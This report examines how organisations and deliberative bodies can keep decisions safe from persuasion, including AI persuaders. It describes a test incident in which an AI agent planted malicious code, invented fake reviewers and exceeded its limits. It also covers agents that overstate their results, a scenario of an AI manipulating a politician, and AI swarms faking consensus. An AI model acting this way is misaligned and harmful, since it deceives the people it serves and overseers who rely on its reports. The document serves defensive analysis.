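Other studies of group lie detection have had mixed results. *Individual and small group accuracy in judging truthful and deceptive communication* (Frank, Paolantonio and colleagues, 2004) found that groups of six judged lies better than individuals did, but not truths. *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals* (Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues) mentions two studies in which pairs or small groups did no better than individuals. In its own experiment, people judged written accounts of vacations, read other participants' judgments and reasons, and could then revise their answers. Reading 13 other opinions raised accuracy from 63.6% to 67.9%. Reading one raised it from 65.3%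 to 66.3%, which was not statistically significant. So messaging one colleague and reading the reply may help very little.

These experiments also differ from workplace consultation because the groups heard the liar themselves. In the $2 million transfer, only the clerk has heard the caller, and the clerk honestly repeats a false story. A colleague who listens to the clerk for signs of lying will find none, and so needs the original email or a recording of the call.

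Even with the recording, the group's verdict would be too inaccurate for screening payment requests. If half of the statements in Klein and Epley's first experiment were lies, the groups must have doubted about 40% of the true ones. At that rate, if one payment request in 500 were fraudulent, a group would flag more than 300 honest requests for every fraudulent one it caught. Colleagues are more useful for finding a fact that someone can check, such as the date of the last change to the account, than for judging whether a caller sounded sincere.

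### What the colleague has heard

James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson showed in 2003 that conversation can remove a persuader's influence if the people talking have heard different things. Their participants read articles that framed American campaign finance reform as a question of either free speech or the power of special interests. The framing shifted opinions among people who did not discuss the article and among those who talked only to people who had read the same version. The effect disappeared among those whose groups included readers of both versions.

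Two approvers who have read the same AI-written summary are like the groups whose members all read the same version. They can discuss it at length without learning what it left out. The mixed groups had an advantage that a company can't count on, because the researchers had supplied the opposing frame. A colleague who hasn't read the summary may have no competing account to offer, which is another reason for that colleague to start from the original records.

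### Permission to refuse

Some employees go along with a request despite their doubts because they think refusing a chief executive would be strange or insubordinate. Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s suggest that one dissenter can help them a lot. Participants said which of three lines matched another in length after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. They agreed with the actors about 37% of the time, although people working alone almost never made such mistakes. When one actor gave the right answer, participants were wrong only a quarter as often.

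In another variation, the dissenting actor chose a line even further from the right length than the majority's. Participants' errors still fell to 9%. The dissenter had given them no useful information about the lines, so the drop must have come largely from seeing someone disagree with the majority.

Stanley Milgram found a similar effect with an authority instead of a majority. In his experiments of the early 1960s, a scientist told participants to give another person what appeared to be increasingly severe electric shocks. In the comparison version, 26 of 40 people continued to the maximum of 450 volts. When two actors posing as fellow participants refused to go on, one after 150 volts and the other after 210, only 4 of 40 continued to the end. Some participants later said they had doubted the shocks were real, so the exact rates are uncertain.

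Milgram also ran a version in which participants did a minor task while an actor pressed the switch, and 37 of 40 stayed until the end. Separation of duties can create a similar risk, since an employee who only prepares a payment may feel that refusing it is somebody else's job. The company should tell each person that they are expected to stop a request they doubt.

A colleague's dissent can give people permission to refuse, but this helps only those who already want to. Most of Asch's participants could see the right answer, and many of Milgram's were visibly distressed by what they were doing. By contrast, a clerk who believes the supplier has changed banks has no wish to refuse the payment. Dissent is therefore probably most useful against impersonated executives and false deadlines, which rely on pressure, and less useful against an assistant that has gradually built a convincing case.

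### Employees who report to everyone

Colleagues can also protect people they never speak to by reporting suspicious emails. In the 15-month study mentioned earlier, *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) gave employees of a large company a button for doing this. Training may have done harm in that study, but the button worked well. On average, about 10% of the reports of simulated phishing emails arrived within five minutes of delivery and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if a campaign reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report it.

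When employees report suspicious emails, the large number of targets also helps the company. In the earlier example, 20 employees who each had a 10% chance of clicking gave the attacker an 88% chance of success. If each also has a 10% chance of reporting the email, the company has an 88% chance of getting at least one report. The security team can then remove the email from every inbox, although someone may click before the report arrives.

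Employees often reported harmless emails. About 68% of reports were correct, or 79% if spam counts as worth reporting. Software sorted most of them, leaving the company's staff only about 1.5 emails a day to examine. People kept reporting throughout the study, and those who received thanks or confirmation for a correct report later reported more. Over the last five months, their reports led the researchers to 252 real large-scale phishing campaigns.

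Only 6% of employees who fell for a simulated phishing email and received no training afterward reported it immediately, so warnings have to come mostly from people who weren't fooled. This is a serious problem when an AI persuader writes a different message to each target or talks to only one employee, because nobody else may see anything to report. A company can partly address this by asking staff to report the type of request, such as a call about changed bank details, so that colleagues have heard of it before they receive one.

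### How discussion goes wrong

Discussion can make people who already agree more certain. Mercier and Sperber explain that each person contributes reasons that nobody challenges, so everyone leaves with more reasons for the same view. They attribute this polarization to artificial settings in which people must discuss something they don't dispute. Requiring two people to consult each other after the same AI has persuaded them both creates such a setting.

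Discussion doesn't always polarize like-minded groups. In four of Carbone and colleagues' groups, every member initially believed a false story, but 5 of these 12 people judged it false after discussing it. The sample is tiny, and nobody had set out to persuade these students, so their beliefs may have been easier to change than a targeted employee's.

Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 studies in which some of the facts needed for the best decision were known to only one member. These groups were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information, and they spent far more of their discussion on facts they shared. In the transfer example, the clerk and the manager both know that the invoice is real and due on Friday. If only the manager knows that the supplier's finance office closes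 on Thursdays, they may spend the conversation on the invoice and never establish that the call could not have happened.

The most dangerous participant may be a confident colleague whom the AI has already persuaded. The others trust this colleague, so hearing the AI's arguments from them could start a persuasion cascade. The evidence on how far people would follow is mixed. Carbone and colleagues describe work on reasoning problems in which the quality of arguments mattered more than the speaker's confidence. In their own experiment, 30 of 45 students became more accurate when their partners had started out more accurate than they had. Fewer students, but still over a third (16 of 44), became less accurate when their partners had started out less accurate.

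*Two to Tango* (Minson, Liberman and Ross, 2011) found that people working in pairs gave too little weight to a partner's estimate, especially when it differed greatly from their own. A clerk who has been persuaded about the supplier is therefore likely to discount a colleague who thinks the story is false. Discussion may also leave everyone surer than the evidence justifies, since members of the groups Frank and colleagues studied reported more confidence in their abilities afterward.

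### A procedure for consulting

Suppose the payments clerk must consult a colleague before sending the $2 million. The findings above suggest the following steps.

1. The company names the colleague in advance. It chooses someone who knows the supplier and has neither spoken to the caller nor used the same AI assistant. Druckman and Nelson's experiment directly supports choosing someone with a different source of information. Knowledge probably matters more than numbers. Collins, in *Group deliberation*, cites a review of 50 years of research in which groups were typically about as accurate as their second-best member. Familiarity may help as well, since *Detecting ulterior motives from verbal cues in group deliberations* cites research in which established groups detected deception better than individuals.

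2. The clerk hands over the original email, the contract and the payment history, but withholds their own conclusion and the caller's explanation. This step is an inference from Asch's work on conformity and from the fact that the clerk sincerely believes the story.

3. The colleague privately writes down how likely the request is to be genuine, on a scale from 1 to 6, and which fact would settle the matter. Writing avoids the pressure of speaking up in turn. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making* describes how President Kennedy sometimes had advisers state their opinions aloud before they discussed the Bay of Pigs invasion, which encouraged conformity.

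4. The two then talk for about five minutes, starting with anything only one of them knows. Minson and colleagues found that reaching a joint estimate by discussion improved accuracy more than just exchanging numbers. Starting with unshared facts is a plausible remedy for the bias toward shared ones, but these experiments did not test it.

5. Each records a final answer of yes, no or "can't tell", and anything except two yeses holds the payment. Frank and colleagues let groups return a "hung" verdict, and those that did so more often were more accurate, probably because they used it for the hardest cases.

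6. A refusal stands until someone confirms the request through out-of-band verification. The colleague's reasons go into the record, and the security team hears about any suspected fraud.

The third step conflicts with one of Klein and Epley's findings. Quartz's *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying* describes their fourth experiment, in which some people judged the speakers alone before discussing them and others discussed them first. People's first judgments carried over to their next ones, and those who discussed first did better. But *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) reports that people's numerical estimates improved when they made an estimate alone, discussed the question online and then estimated again. In related experiments, discussing the question without first making an independent estimate made people less accurate, because it narrowed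 the range of answers they considered.

A graded rating may reduce the conflict. Carbone and colleagues' students also judged alone first, yet discussion still helped them. The researchers suggest that a six-point scale made it easier to adjust a judgment than Klein and Epley's choice between truth and lie. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

The reason to record a judgment first is stronger when either person can block the payment. In the earlier example of two independent approvers, the persuader fools both 4% of the time and exactly one 32% of the time. Suppose talking prevents the payment in 40% of the cases where both are fooled. That lowers the failure rate by 1.6 percentage points. But if the fooled person persuades the other in more than 5% of the cases where they disagree, talking causes more failures than it prevents, because 5% of 32% is also 1.6%. Step six removes this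 danger by letting talk change a yes to a no but never a no to a yes. The failure rate then falls from 4% to 2.4%.

The 40% figure is only an illustration, close to the 5 in 12 students who corrected themselves in Carbone and colleagues' groups where everyone was initially wrong. The argument for protecting refusals depends less on that figure than on how rarely both people are fooled. If their errors share a common cause, both are fooled more often and discussion has more to correct, but they also have less independent knowledge to correct each other with.

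No published experiment appears to have tested the whole procedure or measured whether consulting a human colleague protects someone from a conversational AI persuader. The speakers in Klein and Epley's videos could not answer objections, and neither could a news story or a phishing email. An AI persuader could prepare the clerk for the colleague's questions, as scammers in Singapore coach their victims, and could answer each new doubt if the clerk returned to the conversation. The clerk should therefore stop talking to the caller or the assistant until the consultation is over. The clerk and the colleague should also talk directly, since the persuader may otherwise supply a fake colleague or write the real one's replies.

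## Making sure colleagues and advisers are real and independent

Every check so far relies on the second person being real and making up their own mind. An AI can defeat a group without persuading each member separately if it fakes the other members, joins the group, or advises everyone in it.

### Faking the group

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud. The sender then invited the employee to a video call with convincing fakes of the financial officer and several other colleagues, which fraudsters had made from existing recordings. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

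The employee's first judgment was correct, but an apparent meeting with colleagues overturned it. If a company tells staff to talk to someone when they have doubts, fraudsters have a reason to pose as that person. Nobody in the fake meeting dissented, and in Asch's experiments a single dissenter made it much easier to refuse to go along with the group. Hong Kong police said the fake participants hardly interacted with the employee and mostly gave instructions, so an unexpected question might have exposed them. Asking one is a weaker test now that software can answer questions in a copied voice.

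The fraudsters chose who was on the call. Phoning the financial officer at the number in the company directory would have exposed the fraud however good the fakes were, because the fraudsters had no control over who answered. A second approver would also have helped if the company, rather than whoever requested the payment, had chosen that person.

People planned the Arup fraud, but in July 2026 an AI model invented colleagues without anyone telling it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes how an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Only the project's maintainers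 could accept the change, so the agent researched them, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve it. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one of the fake accounts posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code.

The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Agents acted outside the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those to Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within its limits. The incident shows that a model can invent a fake second reviewer on its own, but given that mistake, it doesn't show how often an ordinary office assistant would do this.

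The project's approval rule mattered as much as the maintainer's alertness. The agent could add any number of accounts to the discussion, but none of them could accept the code. If the project had accepted any change that two accounts endorsed, the agent could have supplied both. AISI warned that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

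In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of the same tactic on the scale of a society. Platforms could catch older networks of fake accounts because the accounts repeated one script and behaved alike. In a swarm, thousands of AI-run accounts would have different personalities and posting habits, learn from people's reactions and stay in a community for months. Schroeder and colleagues expect such swarms to make an opinion look like the majority view within days. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, but a thousand accounts run by one operator add no more information than that operator has.

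This is a forecast, and past campaigns give some reason for doubt. Schroeder and colleagues note that when a Russian organization ran fake Twitter accounts in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. They blame human labor and blunt messages, which AI would replace, but reaching uninterested people would still be hard. A committee that seeks outside opinion is easier to reach, because it is already paying attention when it reads online reviews of a supplier or counts responses to a public consultation.

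### Joining the group

An AI can also influence a group by taking part openly. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, had 127 British and American participants discuss their opinions with three AI agents in a four-round group chat. For some participants, all three agents disagreed with them throughout. For others, one agent disagreed and two supported them. In a third version, one agent disagreed at first, then one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

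On factual questions, participants changed their opinions fastest and most when all three agents opposed them, and least when one opposed them and two supported them. When the supporters switched sides one by one, participants' confidence rose later but ended higher than with a single opponent. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when the information stays the same. The number of agents on each side mattered much less on questions of value, such as which policy is better. Participants facing three opponents presumably also read more opposing arguments, so social pressure may not explain the whole difference.

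The tactic sometimes backfired. When agents sounded repetitive or scripted, some participants suspected coordination and held more firmly to their original view. Some dismissed the agents who agreed with them as yes-men and took the lone dissenter more seriously. A persuader using several agents would therefore be more effective if the agents sounded different from one another, and perhaps if one began as a skeptic.

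*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) tested such a false skeptic on 480 people in Japan. One AI argued for healthier eating over five turns. In three of the four conditions, a second AI called Yuu joined as a fellow listener and raised doubts. In two of these, Yuu said in the third turn that it was convinced, and participants' acceptance jumped in that turn. The table compares attitude changes on a five-point scale with those of people who had no fellow listener.

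| Yuu's behavior | Difference in attitude change (points) | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Chats with the participant first, then becomes convinced | +0.27 | No |
| Becomes convinced without a chat first | −0.16 | No |
| Chats with the participant first, stays unconvinced | −0.36 | Yes |

People were persuaded far more with the friendly convert than with the friendly skeptic, but neither convert reliably made the message more persuasive than it was with no fellow listener. The clearest result is that a companion who stays unconvinced protects people from being persuaded. An organization could give an employee a skeptical partner, human or AI, during a negotiation, but a persuader could also send a skeptic to undermine a genuine warning. Participants knew that Yuu was a "dialogue agent", so the experiment doesn't show how much influence a convert could have by passing as a human colleague.

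Agents may also shape a group without trying to persuade anyone. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and agents into groups of 24 and had every member describe the same abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, each member wrote a description, then saw a randomly assigned partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. The researchers measured how similar the whole group's descriptions were at the end.

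With three agents in the group, members agreed 8% more closely than in an all-human group, and the agents tended to adopt human wording. With eight agents, agreement fell by 23%. With 18 agents and six people, agreement was strong again, but the people had moved toward the agents' language. Human-led groups tended to see something like a sitting rabbit, while agent-led groups listed triangles and squares.

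In the groups that were one-third agents, Chen and colleagues measured the agents' contribution to the final shared words at 60.7%, adjusted for the number of agents and people so that 50% would mean equal influence per head. Each agent therefore had about one and a half times as much influence as each person. The agents started with similar wording because they ran the same model, and they changed it less than people did. When the researchers told the agents to stick to their own wording more firmly, the agents had more influence over the underlying ideas, but the group as a whole agreed less.

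The experiment is better evidence of how a team's vocabulary forms than of how a team approves contracts, because nobody loses anything by adopting someone else's name for a shape. If several agents on a purchasing team keep calling a new supplier "established", their human colleagues may start to do so without anyone having checked whether it is.

People in this experiment were less willing to adopt a description when they thought it came from an AI. Openly labeling agents may therefore help here, even though plain labels did not reduce persuasion in the earlier experiments. But in groups that were three-quarters agents, people became more willing to adopt descriptions from partners they thought were AI, and agreed less with the description the group had settled on. Keeping agents a small minority seems wise, although no experiment has established how small that minority must be in a real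 committee.

### Advising everyone

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (Rushing, 2026) describes a politician whose AI assistant falsely claims that a longtime adviser is undermining the politician. The chief of staff, who also uses AI, mentions that the adviser has been absent lately. A think tank report written with AI's help finds that the adviser's past recommendations were poor. Letters from constituents, some of them fabricated, demand the action the adviser opposed. When the politician asks the assistant for the case against its claim, it gives the weakest arguments available. Over a month, half a dozen apparently separate sources confirm the story, and all of them trace back to the same AI.

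Verifying identities would not help this politician much, because the chief of staff is real and sincere. In Rushing's scenario, the politician once ignored the AI assistant's warning about an infrastructure bill, which led to $40 million in emergency repairs. After many correct warnings, trusting the next one is reasonable, so the AI does not have to be unusually eloquent.

One reader replied that such an AI would resemble the technical advisers politicians already have, who are often biased, for instance by exaggerating the threats their own field studies, and that democracies have survived them. The reader expected serious trouble only if leaders could no longer follow the issues and had to defer completely. Rushing answered that the scenario was about AI systems that outperform people at every job that can be done remotely. Rushing also argued that a human adviser reaches few decision-makers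 and leaves them to do most of the thinking, whereas an AI might summarize the documents that contradict it.

The comparison with human advisers is reassuring only while the advisers are independent of each other. A general may exaggerate a threat, but a treasury official who wants to save money will probably object. If both prepare their briefings with the same AI, the minister hears the same bias from each of them. This could happen well before AI outperforms people at everything.

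A British case from 2025 shows how a single source can mislead a group even when nobody intends it. A safety group in Birmingham, made up of several public bodies, barred the fans of an Israeli football club from a match. The police evidence cited an earlier match in Britain that an AI assistant had invented. Having several members gave the group little protection because they relied on the police to have checked the evidence.

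#### Whether different models make different mistakes

Using several AI models would solve much of this problem if they made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models on two sets of benchmark results and a résumé-screening task. On one set of benchmark results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had guessed at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

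Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favors answers from models that resemble it. This fits the earlier experiment, in which committees of seven AI models did no better than a typical single model.

These studies tested models that are now well behind the best, so the exact figures may have changed. The correlation *r* in the voting calculations measures how much two approvers tend to be wrong on the same requests. The 60% figure can't be used for *r* because it covers only cases where both models were already wrong, and in a yes-or-no payment decision two wrong answers always match. To find *r* for its own two assistants, an organization would have to compare their failures on its own kind of request.

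Even advisers with different views can mislead people if their agreement looks more meaningful than it is. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 participants made predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers and answered again. Each adviser was right 70% of the time. Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but no more accurate with five than with three. When nearly all the advisers agreed, participants relied on them too much. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

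If the advisers had erred independently, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. Participants may have missed the extra gain because five opinions were hard to weigh, or because the advisers had all learned from the same 500 cases and shared some mistakes. The advisers were simple decision trees, and a language model wrote their explanations, so the experiment is better evidence of how people use a panel than of how alike modern models are.

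### When AI agents do the checking

Organizations may also give the checking to AI agents, which are cheap and don't get tired. However, running several agents separately does not guarantee that they work independently. In the AISI test, the agents were assessed independently, but they could all read and write to the same public website. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. An organization that wants independent checks should make sure that its checking agents cannot leave each other messages or see each other's work before each has recorded a judgment.

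AI reviewers can be easy to fool as well. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents whose reports overstate what they achieved, and AI reviewers that accept those reports. Runs that cheated sometimes accomplished less but looked better to the reviewer. Reviewers were much more likely to catch cheating when their instructions told them to look for it and described what kind. For a payment, this would mean asking the reviewing agent whether the bank details changed this week rather than whether everything seems in order. A persuader could still use a trick that the instructions don't describe.

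### Countermeasures and their limits

#### Verified identity

An organization can tie each approval to a known person, for instance by requiring a physical security key that it issued to that employee. A familiar face on a screen should never count as an approval. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the computer scientist John Douceur showed that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, one party can nearly always pose as many. A company has such an authority because it knows whom it hired, but an open-source project or a public consultation usually doesn't.

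Extending verification to the public has drawbacks. Schroeder and colleagues support stronger proof of identity but point out that millions of people lack formal identity documents, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. Inside a company, hijacking is the main problem of the three. A security key also can't show whether its owner wrote their own comments or pasted in an AI assistant's. For the largest decisions, it may be worth having the approvers meet in person, without their devices, and explain their reasons.

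A group that cannot verify identities can still judge a proposal on its content rather than on how many people support it. The software maintainer did not need to know who was behind the accounts that vouched for the code, because the code was available to examine. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. Similarly, a committee reading 500 submissions to a consultation can look for new facts and arguments, and treat the number of supporters as weak evidence.

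#### Contact details held in advance

The company directory protects against fake colleagues as well as fake suppliers. After a video meeting in which several colleagues ask for a payment, the employee can call any one of them at the number listed in the directory. If everyone on the screen was fake, one call exposes the fraud. The employee should choose whom to call, because otherwise the persuader could suggest someone whose phone it has compromised.

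This works well against impersonation but hardly at all against the other two methods. An AI agent that is openly part of a team's chat is what it appears to be, and the politician's chief of staff would confirm every word. A change to a senior person's number in the directory should go through the same approval and delay as a change to a supplier's bank details.

#### Different AI suppliers

Using models from different companies removes some shared causes of failure. If someone has tampered with one supplier's model, the second approver's assistant may be unaffected. But two products with different names may run the same underlying model, and different models may read the same misleading web page. Lee and Lee propose that software show users whether several agents share tools, memory or sources, and point out when they are repeating the same evidence. A buyer could ask vendors for this information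 now.

Models from different suppliers may also share bad tendencies. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the AISI test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. These problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar results.

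Rushing suggests placing AIs with conflicting goals where they can catch each other's lies and report them to people. If a government uses many copies of only one AI, Rushing would avoid giving the copies a large shared memory that they could use to coordinate. Rushing is unsure whether rival AIs would expose each other or collude, and notes that a person who hears two AIs disagree may start to trust one of them far too much. A disagreement is still useful if the decision then goes automatically to someone who will look at the original evidence.

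#### A reviewer who has not used the AI

The most direct way to keep the same AI advice from misleading every reviewer is to have one reviewer who hasn't seen it. Suppose a misleading summary of a bad request fools 60% of the people who read it. If both approvers read it and otherwise err independently, it fools both 36% of the time. If the second approver works only from the original records and makes a mistake 10% of the time, the request gets through in 6% of cases.

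As in the consultation procedure, colleagues should at first give this reviewer documents without opinions. The organization should choose the documents, because an assistant that selects the evidence can mislead even someone who never uses the assistant. Original records such as a signed contract or a bank statement are best, since the assistant may have written a memo in the same folder.

In the NASA research described earlier, people were less accurate overall without an automated aid than with one, so an unaided reviewer should be added to the process, not replace a colleague who uses the assistant. Unaided reviewers will be harder to find as AI spreads through search engines, email and office software. People who rarely work unaided may lose the skill, and some will quietly consult an assistant when they are busy. An organization can limit the burden by requiring unaided review only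 for its few most dangerous actions, and by rotating the job so that several people stay in practice.

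## Professional duties and deliberative bodies

A company can have an unaided reviewer check a payment because it can hold the money until that person signs. Many important decisions don't involve a single request that a second person could approve. A judge forms a view of a case over several weeks, a doctor recommends a treatment, and a city decides whether to close a road. In the case of the road, people also disagree about what matters as well as about the facts. Professions protect decisions like these by imposing duties on their members, and governments sometimes give a question to a deliberative body, such as a jury or citizens' assembly.

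### How a duty affects someone already persuaded

Suppose an AI assistant has convinced a judge that an honest witness is lying. A rule against discussing the facts with anyone outside the courtroom has a better chance of helping than a reminder to be impartial, which will achieve little because the judge already feels impartial. The judge knows whether they have broken the rule, whatever they believe about the witness, and anyone who finds a record of the conversation will know too. A higher court can then overturn the judgment, and a disciplinary body can punish the judge.

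This kind of duty makes a breach visible and punishable, so the persuader has to convince the judge to risk their career as well as disbelieve the witness. It doesn't correct the false belief or physically prevent the judge from acting on it. It works best when it covers conduct that others can check, such as disclosing a conversation or calling a second doctor.

The American Bar Association's Model Code of Judicial Conduct, which most US states have adopted in some form, bars judges, with few exceptions, from hearing one side of a pending case while the other is absent. A judge who accidentally receives a private message about the case must tell both sides what it said and let them respond. The code also forbids judges to investigate the facts themselves, including online, so a judge who asks a chatbot whether a certain brake tends to fail breaks the rule even if the answer is correct. Private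 messages gave the persuader much of its power in some of the voting models described earlier. The code generally prohibits such messages to judges, but this is hard to enforce when a judge uses a personal phone because nobody else sees the conversation.

A duty to give written reasons lets the losing side look for a mistake and appeal. A judge who disbelieved a witness because of something never raised in court must either admit this or find another reason, which may fail on appeal. However, an AI that has supplied a conclusion can also easily write good reasons for it, so whoever reviews the decision should compare the reasons with the evidence in the file.

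Some professions require a second opinion for the gravest decisions. In the Netherlands, a doctor who intends to end a patient's life at the patient's request must consult an independent doctor, who sees the patient and gives a written opinion. The first doctor must also report the death so that a committee can review it. Van der Heide and colleagues estimated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007 that doctors had reported about 80% of such deaths in 2005. The committees never saw the rest, which may have included the cases that most needed review.

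The professional duty that AI has tested most publicly is lawyers' duty to verify the cases they cite. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers were responsible for a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its assurance. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, which the High Court in London considered in 2025, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research by the client, who had used AI. Looking up each case in a legal database, a source independent of the AI, would have exposed the problem in both instances.

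Punishment has not stopped people from submitting AI-invented material to courts. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 cases involving such material. Many came from people representing themselves, who have no professional duty. The rate of compliance among lawyers is also unknown, because nobody knows how many used AI and checked its work. Invented citations are easy to catch because opposing lawyers can look them up and have a strong reason to, but misleading AI summaries of real cases are harder to spot.

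### When the whole profession uses the same tool

Courts and regulators often judge professionals by what their competent colleagues do. Under the test that English courts have used since the *Bolam* case of 1957, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of doctors accepts the practice. If nearly all doctors came to rely on one AI system's reading of a scan without looking at the scan themselves, a doctor who didn't look would be following normal practice, and the duty to look would lose most of its force. The doctor giving a second opinion would use the same system, and so would the expert witness if the patient sued.

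This would probably happen gradually. Because the AI is usually right, doctors who check every scan would seem slow, and employers would base workloads on the pace of doctors who don't. This is a forecast, but each step would be an ordinary response to time pressure and wouldn't require bad intentions.

Courts and regulators can require more than common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have received storm warnings, although most owners did not supply them. A medical regulator could similarly require doctors to record their own reading of a scan before they see the AI's, even if few currently do. The regulator would have to act while enough doctors can still read scans unaided.

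### How deliberative bodies limit influence

A citizens' jury is a small group of ordinary people who hear witnesses, discuss a public question and make a recommendation. A citizens' assembly is a larger version. Each of their usual design features blocks a different kind of influence.

| Feature | Influence it blocks | Influence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | Packing the body with supporters, or working on known members for months | Opinions already spread through the public |
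| Balanced evidence | Controlling everything members hear | Deciding which positions count as sides |
| Facilitation | Letting a confident member dominate | A biased facilitator |
| Private voting | Pressure, threats and bribes that depend on knowing someone's vote | Beliefs that members already hold |

Random selection is weaker when people can decline. Suppose a persuader has won over 30% of the public. A jury of 12 drawn at random from the whole public has about a 4% chance of having a persuaded majority. But organizers usually invite many people and draw from those who accept. If persuaded people are twice as likely to accept, they make up 46% of the pool, and the chance rises to 29%. Organizers can reduce this danger by asking volunteers for their opinions and choosing a jury whose views match the public's, if they have a reliable survey of the public.

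Private voting seems to conflict with professional duties, which work by making individuals answerable. People in Costello and colleagues' experiments were also more cautious about what they would post publicly than about what they believed. But jurors, unlike judges, break no rule by voting either way, so the main use of knowing a juror's vote is to reward or punish it. A deliberative body can get some of the benefits of both accountability and privacy if members explain their reasons to each other openly and then vote in secret.

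### A citizens' jury on a disputed road

One small Australian jury provides some evidence that deliberation can undo earlier political manipulation. In 2000, researchers convened 12 people for four days to consider the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through a World Heritage area in the country's far northeast. The researchers chose the jurors at random from people who had answered a letter, according to Participedia, an online catalog of public participation projects.

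Campaigners on both sides had made emotional appeals. Opponents said that soil from the road was killing coral reefs, and supporters said that isolated communities needed the road for access. In *Deliberation in the wilderness*, Niemeyer argues that symbolic arguments like these had split people who broadly agreed about the environment. *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) reports how each juror ranked five options, from sealing the road to closing it, and how strongly they agreed with 42 statements. The table shows some of the results.

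| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors who ranked closing the road first | 2 | 7 |
| Jurors who ranked closing the road last | 7 | 0 |
| Jurors who ranked sealing the road last | 3 | 11 |
| Average agreement that erosion from the road is permanently damaging reefs (−4 to 4) | 1.40 | −0.80 |
| Average agreement that the road is important for quick access (−4 to 4) | 0.50 | −0.67 |

Closing the road moved up in 10 of the 12 rankings. The jurors lost confidence in the main claim of each campaign, as one would expect if deliberation had weakened the campaigns' influence. They had considered an existing inland route that also provided access, and they worried more about the development a better road would bring. Jurors with similar views about the issue also ended up with more similar rankings than before. Niemeyer and Dryzek treat this as a sign of better reasoning, because people who agree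 on the reasons should tend to agree on what to do.

The result is still weak evidence. The 12 jurors heard the same witnesses and talked to each other, so they are closer to one observation than to 12. A misleading witness could also have moved 10 people the same way. The jury's rejection of the reef claim doesn't show that the claim was false. The closer match between views and rankings is better evidence that the jury recovered its own judgment, but a persuader who gave everyone the same coherent story might produce that too.

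A later paper, *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023), gives the general idea some support, arguing that ordinary people can reason effectively about politics under the right conditions. None of this shows that a jury could undo an AI's persuasion if its members keep consulting that AI in the evenings. A jury that wants to test an earlier campaign's claims should probably ask members to stop using AI assistants on the subject until they have voted.

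### Influence through the people who run the process

A persuader who can't choose the jurors may still influence the people who organize their work. *Systemic Impacts of Mini-publics* (2017), an evaluation of two local Australian panels, examines recruitment, the question given to the panel, facilitation and expert input. The Bloomfield jury shows how much power people in some of these jobs have.

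Whoever set the jury's question could have prevented jurors from recommending that the road be closed by asking only whether to cover it with gravel or bitumen. Whoever chose the witnesses could have picked none who would mention the inland route. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Goodin and Niemeyer in which members of citizens' juries changed their attitudes more while gathering information and reflecting than during formal discussion. If that is typical, controlling the witness list would help a persuader more than planting a talkative juror.

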